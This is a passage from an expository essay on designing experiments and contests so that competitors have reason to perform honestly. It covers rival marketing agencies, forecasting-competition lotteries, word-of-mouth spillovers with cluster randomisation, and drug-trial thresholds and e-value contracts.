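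$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{20+1}} = 0.436 \quad\text{for the natural action,}\qquad \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{100+1}} = 0.149 \quad\text{for the risky version.}$$

The natural action has the larger value and the rival has no choice to make, so the theorem implies that this design is incentive-compatible. But the competitor is more likely to win with the risky version, and Toulis and colleagues themselves use this case as an example of a design that is *not* incentive-compatible.

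The theorem fails because a competitor wins by scoring more than its rival, and the rival's score doesn't appear in the numerator. It does appear in the proof in their appendix, where the probability of beating $j$ depends on the difference between the two scores. The condition should therefore be that the natural action maximises

$$\frac{f(\chi(\alpha_i)) - f(\chi(A_j))}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}.$$

In the example, this is −1.53 for the natural action and −0.75 for the risky version, so the corrected condition rightly fails.

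Even the corrected condition is enough only when there are two competitors, because it applies to each rival separately. Suppose two rivals have scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and a third competitor can either score exactly 0.1 every time or copy the rivals' distribution. It beats each rival with probability 0.54 if it scores 0.1 and 0.50 if it copies them. But it has to beat both to win, and the probability of that is 0.54² = 0.29 if it scores 0.1 and one third if it copies them. So it does better by copying them, which gives it a lower mean score, even though the corrected condition holds.

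Theorem 4.1 doesn't have this problem. If every version gave a normally distributed score with the same variance, raising the mean would always raise the chance of winning, against any number of rivals. But the delta method makes the variances only approximately equal, and the remaining differences matter.

### A rescaled score picks the same winner

If $f$ is an increasing function, $f(a)$ is greater than $f(b)$ exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. For example, an agency that sells more per customer also has the higher square root of sales per customer. The two scores therefore give the same winner in every possible test, so each version has the same chance of winning under both, and the agencies have the same incentives.

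For purchases, this does no harm. A Poisson count with a higher mean is more likely to exceed any given number, so agencies already do best by raising their mean, and plain average sales are incentive-compatible without the square root. The square root also can't make the design more powerful, although Theorem 4.2 suggests it would. With one customer each and means of 9 and 1, the approximate formulas give the better agency a 0.994 chance of winning with the plain average and 0.998 with the square root. Both scores choose the same agency every time, so the difference comes entirely from the approximations.

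Toulis and colleagues concede that an increasing transformation might not affect power when there is only one block, and they add in a footnote that such transformations don't affect incentives. According to the footnote, the negative reciprocal can still align incentives because it isn't increasing when averages can be negative, but it would make no difference if all outcomes were positive.

So the reciprocal score can change the result only if one agency makes a profit and the other a loss. In that case, the agency that lost money wins. For example, an average of −1 gives a score of 1, while an average of 2 gives a score of −0.5.

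To see what this does to incentives, suppose each agency has 100 customers and the standard deviation of profit is again the square of its mean. The rival delivers a mean of 1, so its average profit has a standard deviation of 1/10 = 0.1. If the competitor delivers a mean of 2, its average has a standard deviation of 4/10 = 0.4. Under the reciprocal score, it wins if its average is either above the rival's or below zero. (The rival's average is ten standard deviations above zero, so one can ignore the chance that the rival makes a loss.)

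| Competitor's mean | Chance of winning, delta method | Chance of winning, reciprocal score | Chance of winning, plain average | Chance of winning with a loss, reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9998 | 0.992 | 0.992 | less than 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | above 0.999999 | 0.996 | 0.626 | 0.369 |

An agency that can choose between means of 2 and 3 still does better with 2, so it hides its quality just as it would under the plain average. If it could also reach a mean of 30, it would prefer that, but its average would then have a standard deviation of 90. It would make a loss in 37% of tests and still win those tests.

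The delta method misses all this because it replaces the curve $-1/x$ with a straight line. The line is accurate for the small deviations that occur in most tests, but an agency that is well ahead loses only when a deviation is large. A bigger test makes losses rarer for both versions but doesn't solve the problem. Whenever both averages are positive, the winner is the same as under the plain average, where the number of customers cancels out of the comparison between versions.

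### What the square root does across blocks

When the company adds up scores from several blocks, rescaling them can change which agency has the higher total, even if it doesn't change which agency scores higher in each block. Toulis and colleagues simulate a test with two agencies and two blocks of customers. The better agency sells an average of 5 items per customer in one block and 10 in the other, while its rival sells 4.25 and 9.95. The company adds up either each agency's average sales in the two blocks or the square roots of those averages. The table shows how often the better agency won in 10,000 repetitions.

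| Customers per block | Sum of averages | Sum of square roots | Gain from the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 65% | 3 points |
| 10 | 67% | 72% | 5 points |
| 25 | 77% | 82% | 5 points |
| 50 | 85% | 91% | 6 points |
| 100 | 93% | 97% | 4 points |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | none |

The improvement depends on where the better agency has its lead. Here, almost all of the lead is in the block with fewer sales, where results vary less by chance, and the square root gives that block more weight. If the rival instead sold 4.95 and 9.25, the lead would be in the busier block, and the square root would lower the better agency's chance of winning. With 50 customers per block, the normal approximation puts that chance at 0.85 with plain averages and 0.82 with square roots.

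The square root can also introduce a new incentive problem. Suppose an agency can sell 5 items per customer in one block and 10 in a second block of the same size. By moving some effort from the second block to the first, it could sell 5.5 and 9.4 instead. The company would prefer the original split, because its sales rates add up to 15 rather than 14.9. But the square roots add up to 5.40 for the original split and 5.41 after the move, so the agency would move the effort. Toulis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an agency's choice in one block doesn't limit its choice in another, and they warn that trade-offs between blocks could affect incentives.

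### Choosing the winner by lottery

The incentive to gamble comes from the rule that the higher average wins outright. An agency that is just behind gets nothing, and one that is far ahead gets no more than one that is just ahead. To remove the incentive, the company can make the chance of winning rise in a straight line with the outcome. Suppose every outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the company draws the winner by a lottery in which agency 1 wins with probability

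$$\frac12 + \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_2}{2},$$

where $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_2$ are the two average outcomes. Before the test, agency 1's chance of winning is the mean of this expression, which is $1/2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)/2$. The variance doesn't appear in it. As long as agency 1 can't affect its rival's customers, it does best by making $\mu_1$ as high as possible, whatever the rival does, so the natural action is a dominant strategy. This is exact for any number of customers, and it also holds for gambles that succeed or fail with every customer at once.

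However, the lottery is not very good at finding the better agency. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the better one wins with probability 0.55, even if the company tests a million customers. On average, the company hires an agency with a mean of 0.555, compared with 0.55 if it tossed a coin.

Profits are harder to score than purchases because the company first has to rescale them to between 0 and 1. If profit per customer could be anywhere from −50 to 50, average profits of 9 and 2 would become 0.59 and 0.52, and the better agency would win with probability 0.535. A narrower range would give the better agency a higher chance of winning, but the company would have to cut off the most extreme results, and agencies would maximise the average of what was left.

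Giving each agency a chance of winning proportional to its average, $\bar Y_1/(\bar Y_1 + \bar Y_2)$, would reward caution. Suppose the rival always gets 0.5. Agency 1 can also get 0.5 for certain, or it can run a campaign that gets 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.55. The safe campaign wins with probability 0.5. The campaign with the higher mean wins with probability 0.17 if it goes badly and 0.67 if it goes well, or 0.42 on average. Under the lottery based on the difference, it would win with probability 0.525.

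### The same problem in forecasting contests

Researchers have developed such lotteries furthest for forecasting contests, in which people state the probabilities of future events and the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Organisers usually score a forecast $y$ with the quadratic rule $1 - (y - x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This scoring rule is *proper*, so forecasters get the highest score on average by stating what they really believe.

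But stating one's beliefs isn't always the best way to finish first. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob is closest if the event happens and Charlie is closest if it doesn't. If she said 0 or 1 instead, she would win half the time.

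This also happens in practice. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can give forecasters a strict incentive to be truthful. A set of yes-or-no events can turn out in only finitely many ways, so a forecast can produce only finitely many patterns of winning and losing. Since there are infinitely many possible forecasts, some must share the same pattern and so do equally well however the events turn out.

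Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), gives forecaster $i$ the prize with probability

$$\frac1n + \frac1n\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters and $R_i$ is a proper score between 0 and 1. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which goes up or down depending on how their score compares with the average of the others. For two competitors, this is the lottery from the marketing example with scores in place of average outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no truthful mechanism that meets some mild conditions is more likely to pick the more accurate forecaster. In that setting, the lottery's poor accuracy is therefore the price of exact truthfulness.

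With many events, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across them and hold a single lottery, but even a perfect forecaster then wins with probability at most $2/n$. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and forecasters believe that knowing one outcome would not help them predict the others, everyone still has reason to report truthfully. The probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

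### Many small lotteries between two agencies

The company can use the same idea by pairing each of agency 1's customers at random with one of agency 2's, holding a lottery for each pair, and hiring the agency that wins more lotteries. If customers' outcomes are independent, agency 1 wins each lottery with probability $1/2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)/2$. Its chance of being hired depends only on that probability and the number of pairs, so the agency still has no reason to care about variance.

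With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the better agency now wins with probability 0.84 after 100 pairs and 0.999 after 1,000. The lotteries still waste some information. If each customer either buys or doesn't, comparing the agencies' averages over 100 customers each would give the better agency a 0.92 chance of winning, and agencies couldn't gamble with such outcomes anyway.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose the rival gets 0.6 from every customer. Agency 1 can get 0.5 from every customer, or it can try a slogan that gets 0.9 from everyone with probability 4/9 and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 0.4. In a single lottery, the steady campaign wins with probability 0.45 and the slogan with probability 0.40, so the agency prefers the better campaign. But with thousands of small lotteries, the steady campaign almost never wins, while the slogan wins whenever it catches on, about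 44% of the time. An experimenter who fears such gambles has to choose between a single lottery that often picks the wrong agency and a series of lotteries that again rewards the gamble.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee finding the best forecaster if all events are copies of one another, because the organiser learns no more from a thousand such events than from one.

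### How many events a truthful contest needs

A separate lottery for each event works poorly when there are many forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among $n - 1$ terrible ones. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability only $2/n$, while each of the others wins with probability slightly below $1/n$. With 100 forecasters and 100 events, the perfect one wins two lotteries on average, and at least one of the 99 others will probably win more. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events has to grow in proportion to $n \log n$. If everybody were truthful and the highest score won, the number of events would only have to grow with $\log n$.

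They therefore accept a small amount of dishonesty. In their mechanism, a forecaster wins with probability proportional to

$$\exp(\eta \times \text{total score}),$$

where a small $\eta$ makes the lottery nearly even and a large one makes the highest score almost certain to win. For small $\eta$, changing the forecast for one event changes the chance of winning almost in a straight line with the score for that event. As a result, for $\eta$ below 1/4, any forecast more than $4\eta$ away from what the forecaster believes is worse than some other forecast, whatever the others do.

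Suppose an organiser wants a 95% chance of choosing someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, where accuracy is 1 minus the mean squared distance from the true probabilities. Putting these values into the bounds that Frongillo and colleagues prove gives the following numbers of events, which guarantee the result, though fewer may be enough.

| Rule | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
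|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is truthful | 1,520 | 2,440 |
| Exponential lottery | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| One lottery per event | 444,000 | 68 million |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events a contest needs, "up to constant factors". The number does grow at the same rate, but the constant in their guarantee is about 100, and few contests have the 166,000 events it can require. The Kaggle basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. For a company with two agencies, growth with the number of competitors, $n$, hardly matters.

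The exponential lottery also works when some events are correlated. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that if each event is strongly correlated with up to $b$ others, the same kind of guarantee holds with about $b^2$ times as many events. If each event is correlated with ten others, the competition needs roughly a hundred times as many events, so the result is little help against a shock that affects every event.

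### Is a long contest truthful without a lottery?

Having many events isn't always enough to keep forecasters roughly honest, although many organisers believe it is. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, with an example in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing and say 0.5 each time.

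Suppose the more likely outcome of each event has probability 0.9. An informed forecaster who says 0.9 beats someone who says 0.5 if the more likely outcome happens in more than 70% of events. If they say 0.7, they need only more than 60%. They therefore have reason to understate their confidence, just as a strong agency has reason to deliver less than it can. With more events, this choice is less likely to affect who wins, but understating still gives the forecaster a better chance. Monroe and colleagues prove that such contests have no approximately truthful equilibrium, however many events there are.

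The best forecaster may still win even if forecasts are dishonest. With 32 events, the informed forecaster in this example would win more than 99.9% of the time by telling the truth. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough events, the highest-score rule still selects the best forecaster despite distorted forecasts. That may be acceptable to an organiser who only wants to hire someone, but not to one who needs to use the forecasts.

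They also find that, under the usual rule, two forecasters will be approximately truthful if they are close in ability and sufficiently unsure about each other's forecasts. Each is then in the middle of the curve that relates score to the chance of winning, where the curve is almost straight. With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the rest, which makes exaggeration attractive again.

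### Why organisers avoid lotteries

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has ever used ELF or the exponential lottery. They think the randomness of these methods is an important reason, because organisers want the same entries always to produce the same winner.

Randomness also makes it hard for a company to keep its promise to hold a lottery. Once the test has shown averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the company would rather hire the better agency than risk drawing the worse one. If the agencies expect it to do that, they are again in a contest that the higher average wins, and they have a reason to gamble. To prevent this, the company would have to let someone else run the draw or bind itself by contract.

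Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method without randomness. They compare each forecast with the combined forecast of the most accurate other competitors, instead of with what happened, which is partly luck. Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway. A forecaster who said 6% would get a very bad score under the usual rule, but a good one under this method if the combined forecast was about 4%.

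Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. Its scores on a random subset of the questions predicted accuracy on ten other questions better than the usual scores did. Old data can't show whether the method would make forecasters more honest. They prove only that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser can compare forecasts with the true probabilities. Their method uses estimates of these probabilities instead, and they say its incentives are hard to analyse directly. The method is also hard to apply to agencies, which produce sales rather than competing estimates of the same quantity.

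Even a lottery with the right incentives works only if competitors understand it. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* reviews experiments on whether mechanisms that are incentive-compatible in theory remain so when people use them. An agency used to contests in which the highest score wins may keep gambling even though the lottery gives it no reason to.

### Paying in proportion to results

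The company could also pay both agencies for their results during the test instead of picking a winner. An agency that earns a fixed commission on profit and cares only about its expected income does best with the version that has the highest mean profit. Witkowski and colleagues point out that proper scoring rules work the same way for forecasters when the organiser pays everyone according to their score. They suggest that organisers still prefer contests because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer.

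A commission does little to discourage gambling if the agencies are also competing for a contract. In the previous section's example of close rivals with 100 customers each, the risky version raised the weaker agency's chance of winning from 0.14 to 0.28 and lowered its mean profit per customer from 2 to 1.9. That reduces profit by 10 over the whole test, but if the contract is worth 1,000 to the agency, the better chance of winning is worth about 138. To outweigh that, the company would have to pay a commission of nearly 14 for every 1 of profit.

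The payment therefore has to replace the prize. For example, the company could divide the year's customers between the agencies, using the lottery's formula to set their shares. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the better agency would get 55% of the customers on average and the other 45%, and the company's average result would be 0.555, the same as with a single lottery. Neither agency would lose everything through bad luck, and the company could still change the division later. But an agency that dislikes risk might choose a safer version with a lower mean to avoid a very small share. A lottery for the whole contract has only two possible results, so even a cautious agency wants the highest chance of winning.

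## What if one competitor's work changes another's results?

So far, each agency's sales have depended only on its own campaign. With word of mouth between customers, they also depend on the rival's.

Toulis and colleagues model this with two agencies that each choose a *seed set*, a number of people to target with a promotion. The company doesn't count what the seeds buy. It counts purchases in each agency's *test set*, a separate random sample of customers who hear about the product by word of mouth. Agency $i$'s version is a pair of purchase rates $(\lambda_i, \lambda_i')$. Its seeds produce $\lambda_i$ purchases per customer in its own test set. They would produce $\lambda_i'$ in the other test set if those customers were its own, but since they are the rival's, only a fraction $\gamma$ of this arrives, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The average purchases are therefore

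$$\text{test set 1: } \lambda_1 + \gamma\lambda_2', \qquad \text{test set 2: } \lambda_2 + \gamma\lambda_1'.$$

If agency 1 had the contract, a copy of it would replace the rival, and the discount would not reduce the results. Its performance is therefore $\lambda_1 + \lambda_1'$.

### Why an agency holds back its own word of mouth

If the higher average wins, agency 1's expected lead is

$$(\lambda_1 - \gamma\lambda_1') - (\lambda_2 - \gamma\lambda_2').$$

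The company wants $\lambda_1 + \lambda_1'$ to be large, but agency 1 wants $\lambda_1 - \gamma\lambda_1'$ to be large, so sales to the rival's customers count against it. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agency can deliver $(\lambda_1, \lambda_1')$ of either (5, 1) or (4, 4). Choosing (4, 4) sells more in total, 8 against 6, but adds only 2 to the agency's lead, while (5, 1) adds 4.5. The agency prefers (5, 1) whatever its rival does, because it sells more to the agency's own customers and less to the rival's. If the rival delivers (4, 4) and each agency has ten customers, switching from (4, 4) to (5, 1) raises agency 1's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.99.

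The wrong agency can win even if neither can choose what it delivers. If agency 1 can only deliver (4, 4) and agency 2 can only deliver (5, 1), they average 4.5 and 7 purchases per customer, but 2 of agency 2's 7 come from agency 1's campaign. Agency 2 wins although it is worse, and a larger test makes this mistake more likely.

No other way of scoring these two averages would solve the problem. If both are 6, both agencies may have delivered (4, 4). Agency 1 may instead have delivered (6, 4) and agency 2 (4, 0), for totals of 10 and 4, or the other way round. The company needs different data, because two averages can't determine four unknown rates.

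### Two groups, with a test set for each agency in both

Toulis and colleagues propose splitting the customers into two groups, then dividing each group at random between the agencies. Agency $i$'s seeds produce a rate of $\lambda_i$ in group $i$ and $\lambda_i'$ in the other group, and the discount applies to the rival's customers in both. The last column of the table gives the averages for the same two agencies, with rates of (4, 4) for agency 1 and (5, 1) for agency 2, and $\gamma = 0.5$.

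| Test set | Average purchases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, agency 1's customers | $\lambda_1 + \gamma\lambda_2'$ | 4.5 |
| Group 1, agency 2's customers | $\lambda_2' + \gamma\lambda_1$ | 3 |
| Group 2, agency 1's customers | $\lambda_1' + \gamma\lambda_2$ | 6.5 |
| Group 2, agency 2's customers | $\lambda_2 + \gamma\lambda_1'$ | 7 |

The first and last rows are the original design. The new middle rows give each agency customers in the group where only its rival used to gain from its word of mouth.

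With four averages, the company can estimate all four rates. Toulis and colleagues do this with matrices, but it is enough to add up each agency's two averages. Call the sums $S_1$ and $S_2$, and write $q_i = \lambda_i + \lambda_i'$ for the performance of agency $i$'s version. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_1] = q_1 + \gamma q_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_2] = q_2 + \gamma q_1.$$

Solving these two equations gives the estimates

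$$T_1 = \frac{S_1 - \gamma S_2}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad T_2 = \frac{S_2 - \gamma S_1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

In the example, the sums are 11 and 10 and the estimates are 8 and 6, which are the true totals. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

$$T_1 - T_2 = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{1-\gamma}.$$

So as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, the agency with the higher sum also has the higher estimate, and the company can pick the winner without knowing $\gamma$. Toulis and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as known and suggest statistical methods for when it isn't. The company needs those methods only to work out how much each agency would sell alone. If $\gamma$ were 0.2, for instance, agencies with sums of 11 and 10 would sell 9.4 and 8.1 alone, instead of 8 and 6.

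The design also gives agencies the right incentive. One more purchase per customer in $q_1$ adds 1 to agency 1's sum and only $\gamma$ to its rival's. If purchases are independent and follow Poisson distributions, and each test set has $n$ customers, agency 1 wins with probability of about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\frac{(1-\gamma)(q_1-q_2)}{\sqrt{(1+\gamma)(q_1+q_2)}}\right).$$

This rises with $q_1$ whatever the rival does, so the natural action is a dominant strategy.

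Spillovers still reduce the test's power, because they bring the two sums closer together and add noise. If the total rates are 6 and 5 and each test set has 50 customers, the better agency wins with probability 0.98 without spillovers, 0.81 if $\gamma = 0.5$, and 0.56 if $\gamma = 0.9$. To get back to 0.98, the company would need 300 customers per test set for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 9,500 for $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\gamma = 1$, the two test sets in each group have the same average, so the test is no better than a coin toss.

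### What the two-group design assumes

All the information about which agency is better comes from the discount, and it is not obvious why there should be one. The agencies in this model reach customers only by word of mouth, and a friend's recommendation doesn't depend on which agency will get credit for the purchase. The only reason Toulis and colleagues give is that the customers are in the other agency's test set. In practice, something would have to make an agency's campaign work better on its own customers, such as a coupon that only they can use.

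But an agency that knows who its customers are can also choose seeds who have many friends among them. That was the problem with the original design, and it could happen again inside each group. The model rules it out by assuming that each agency has a single rate per group before the discount. The company could try to make this assumption true by having the agencies commit to their seeds before it assigns customers, but then it wouldn't need two groups. If it assigned customers at random after the agencies chose their seeds, $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ would be equal on average even in the original design, and an agency would increase its lead by increasing both. The two groups are therefore useful mainly where agencies can target a whole group, such as the students of one university, but not their own customers within it.

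The discount also has to be the same for both agencies. Suppose agency 1 would sell 6 in total and half of its influence reaches agency 2's customers, while agency 2 would sell 5 and a fifth of its influence reaches agency 1's customers. The sums are then 7 and 8, so the worse agency wins. Both agencies still have reason to sell as much as they can, but also to make their campaigns harder to pass on.

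Finally, the calculation is for two agencies whose effects add up. Effects don't add up if a customer needs only one of the product, because a second recommendation adds little. With three or more agencies, the discount still cancels if it is the same between every pair, but that is a strong assumption. Suppose three agencies would sell 6, 5 and 4, and the only spillover is that half of the third agency's influence reaches the second agency's customers. The second agency then scores 7 and beats the first.

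### Keeping the competitors' customers apart

If the company has a good model of how influence spreads among customers, it can try to correct the results afterwards. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for doing this in general networks and in populations where spillovers stay within groups. In a contest, however, the agencies choose whom to influence, so a model based on earlier campaigns may not describe the current one. The main alternative is to assign customers so that few have friends assigned to a rival agency.

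Performance refers to results among customers who get the same agency as all their friends, and assigning people one by one produces very few of these customers. Someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance that they and all their friends get agency 1, so a test with 10,000 such people would contain about five who do. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposed dividing the network into clusters of connected people and assigning each cluster at random. If a person and their friends belong to two clusters, the chance rises to 1 in 4. Clustering makes estimates that rely on these customers much more precise, because the variance under individual assignment can grow exponentially with the number of friends. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes several later designs that reduce variance in related ways.

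A company that simply compares average sales faces a different trade-off, between bias and variance. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) analyses it for experiments that compare treating everyone with treating no one. In the worst case, the bias grows with the average share of a person's friends who are outside their cluster, and the variance grows with the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Dividing 1,000 customers into 10 clusters of 100 instead of 100 clusters of 10 therefore separates fewer friends but makes the variance ten times as large. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) uses the same analysis to recommend, as a rule of thumb, randomising individuals if spillovers are small and there are few clusters, and randomising clusters if spillovers are moderate and there are many clusters.

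Clusters change an agency's incentives as well as the bias, even when they are imperfect. Take the versions (5, 1) and (4, 4) again, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose a share $s$ of the word of mouth that used to reach the rival's customers still leaks, and clusters keep the rest among the agency's own customers. The first version then adds $6 - 1.5s$ to the agency's lead and the second adds $8 - 6s$, so the second, better version gives the larger lead as long as less than 44% leaks. An agency could still look for seeds in the middle of its clusters, where less would leak, but it would gain less from this than before.

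The best field evidence that clusters reduce interference comes from Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025), Holtz, Lobel and colleagues report two experiments run there side by side in March 2019, on 2.6 million listings in total. Both compared higher and lower booking fees. One assigned fees listing by listing, and the other by clusters of up to 1,000 listings that the same people tended to look at. Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing in the first experiment and 0.277 in the second. Holtz and colleagues conclude that interference accounted for at least a fifth of the first estimate, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

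The likely reason is that guests who saw both kinds of listing moved to the cheaper ones, which made the fee look more harmful than it would be if every listing had to charge it. Similarly, an agency that takes sales from its rival during a test would look better than it is. But Airbnb set the fees itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether clusters would stop a competitor from doing this on purpose. Clusters also require more data to reach the same precision. The second experiment had three times as many listings as the first and was only about as precise.

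Ordinary clustering methods can also produce a few enormous clusters, and an agency might win because it got the largest one. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. Its method discourages large clusters and splits any above a limit, which the paper recommends setting between 0.1% and 1% of all users. The method then uses people's behaviour before the experiment to recover some of the lost precision.

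### Separate markets, separate weeks and separate audiences

A company that can't see who knows whom can give each agency its own cities. According to *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025), advertisers often prefer such experiments because they are robust to spillovers between people and don't need data on individual users, but the small number of regions limits their power. Suppose each agency gets five cities, the agencies would sell 6 and 5 per customer on average, and sales per customer vary between cities with a standard deviation of 2. The better agency then wins with probability 0.79, even if every city has a million customers.

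The agencies could also take turns, each getting the whole market for a week at a time. Holtz and colleagues point out that such *switchback* experiments work poorly when effects carry over from one period to the next, as at Airbnb, where guests often return to the site for days or weeks before they book. An agency could exploit this by ending its week with a sale that leads customers to stock up, leaving fewer purchases for its rival.

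Two campaigns can also interfere with each other by reaching the same person. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (Waisman, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) considers platforms where several advertisers run experiments at once. An advertiser that ignores the other experiments learns only the average effect of its adverts under the competition it happened to face, which is of limited use for decisions if that competition varies. In a contest between two agencies the competition will certainly change, because only one of them gets the contract. The company could therefore randomise which of the two campaigns each customer can see, creating four groups that see both campaigns, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the company scored each agency only on the customers who saw its campaign alone, neither would gain by spoiling the other's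 results among those who saw both. However, the number of groups doubles with each further competitor, and customers in different groups may still talk to one another.

Borodin, Braverman and colleagues (2012), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Competitive Influence in Networks*, let the platform choose the seeds. Each advertiser reports how many seeds it wants, and the rules give no advertiser a reason to misreport. With two advertisers, their combined influence is at least half the maximum possible. This would suit a social network that sells advertising to both firms, but it wouldn't help a company find out which agency is better at choosing seeds, because neither agency would be choosing them.

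## What if competitors choose whether to be tested and on whom?

So far, both agencies have taken part in the test and worked with the customers the company gave them. Many competitors have more freedom. A pharmaceutical firm decides which of its drugs to put through a clinical trial, and a surgeon whose patients' death rate is published by the state can turn away the patients most likely to die. Both can mislead the experimenter through these choices without changing the treatment itself.

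Research on entry mostly concerns drug approval. The experimenter is a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the competitor is a firm with a new drug, and the drug has to beat a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers call this field *principal-agent hypothesis testing*.

### A threshold is also an offer

Suppose patients on a new drug do better in a trial than patients on a placebo. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. If a regulator approves drugs with p-values below a threshold of 5%, a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval.

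A 5% threshold limits how often a trial leads to approval of a useless drug, but firms decide which trials to run. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and each firm knows whether its drug works. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm with a useless drug can expect 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million from a trial, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the firm can expect $50 million, or $40 million after paying for the trial. It would break even at a threshold of 1% and lose $5 million on average at 0.5%.

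Suppose also that an effective drug passes with probability 0.8 and that there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. At the 5% threshold, the regulator approves one useless drug for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs are useless. At the 0.5% threshold, all approved drugs work, because no firm would pay to test a useless drug with a 1 in 200 chance of passing.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of the trial

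*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) had already turned this into a rule that the significance threshold should equal the trial's cost to the firm divided by what approval is worth to it. At that threshold, a firm with a useless or harmful product can't expect to profit from a trial. It can't expect to profit by repeating the trial until one succeeds either, because it pays for each attempt.

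The rule offers a reason for thresholds otherwise hard to justify. A regulator who only wanted the better treatment would approve whatever did better in the trial, even by a small margin. According to *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov's earlier version of the argument, one standard approach gives a 5% threshold only if the harm from a wrong approval counts 102 times as much as an equally large missed benefit. A regulator who prepared for the worst case would approve nothing, since any usable test sometimes passes a bad drug. But if firms choose whether to have their drugs tested, the regulator can keep bad drugs out and still approve good ones.

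Tetenov thinks preparing for the worst case is reasonable because bad ideas are nearly unlimited. For example, anyone could propose thousands of worthless school reforms, and a test that made them profitable would attract more of them.

Tetenov's 2017 lectures, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, apply the rule to Phase III, the last and most expensive stage of drug testing. An average Phase III programme cost $119.2 million and an average approved drug was worth about $802 million, which gives a threshold of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much as the average, so their threshold would be 2.7%.

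### Contracts that only effective products are worth

A regulator who sets the threshold this way has to know what approval is worth, and the firm usually knows its market better. Bates and colleagues therefore let the firm choose its own test, but limit what it can earn. In their *statistical contract*, the regulator publishes a menu of functions, each of which sets the most the firm may earn from the drug after each possible trial result. The firm picks one function $f$, pays the cost $C$ of the trial, and may earn up to $f(Z)$, where $Z$ is the result.

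The contract keeps out ineffective products if

$$\mathbb{E}_0[f(Z)] \le C$$

for every function on the menu, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over trials of an ineffective product. (If products can be ineffective in several ways, the condition has to hold for each.) Dividing both sides by $C$ gives $\mathbb{E}_0[f(Z)/C] \le 1$. Statisticians have a name for a measure of evidence with this property. An *e-value* is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is ineffective, so a large e-value is evidence that the product works. A contract is therefore safe against strategic entry exactly when every function on its menu is an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial.

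For example, suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A score starts at 1, rises by 20% for every patient who recovers on the drug, and falls by 20% for every patient who doesn't. If the drug does nothing, each patient multiplies the score by 1 on average, so the final score is an e-value. If 60 out of 100 patients recover, the score is about 7.5, and a firm that paid $10 million for the trial may earn up to $75 million. If 180 out of 300 recover, the score is about 420, which raises the limit to $4.2 billion. A firm with an effective drug can therefore usually escape the limit by running a large enough trial.

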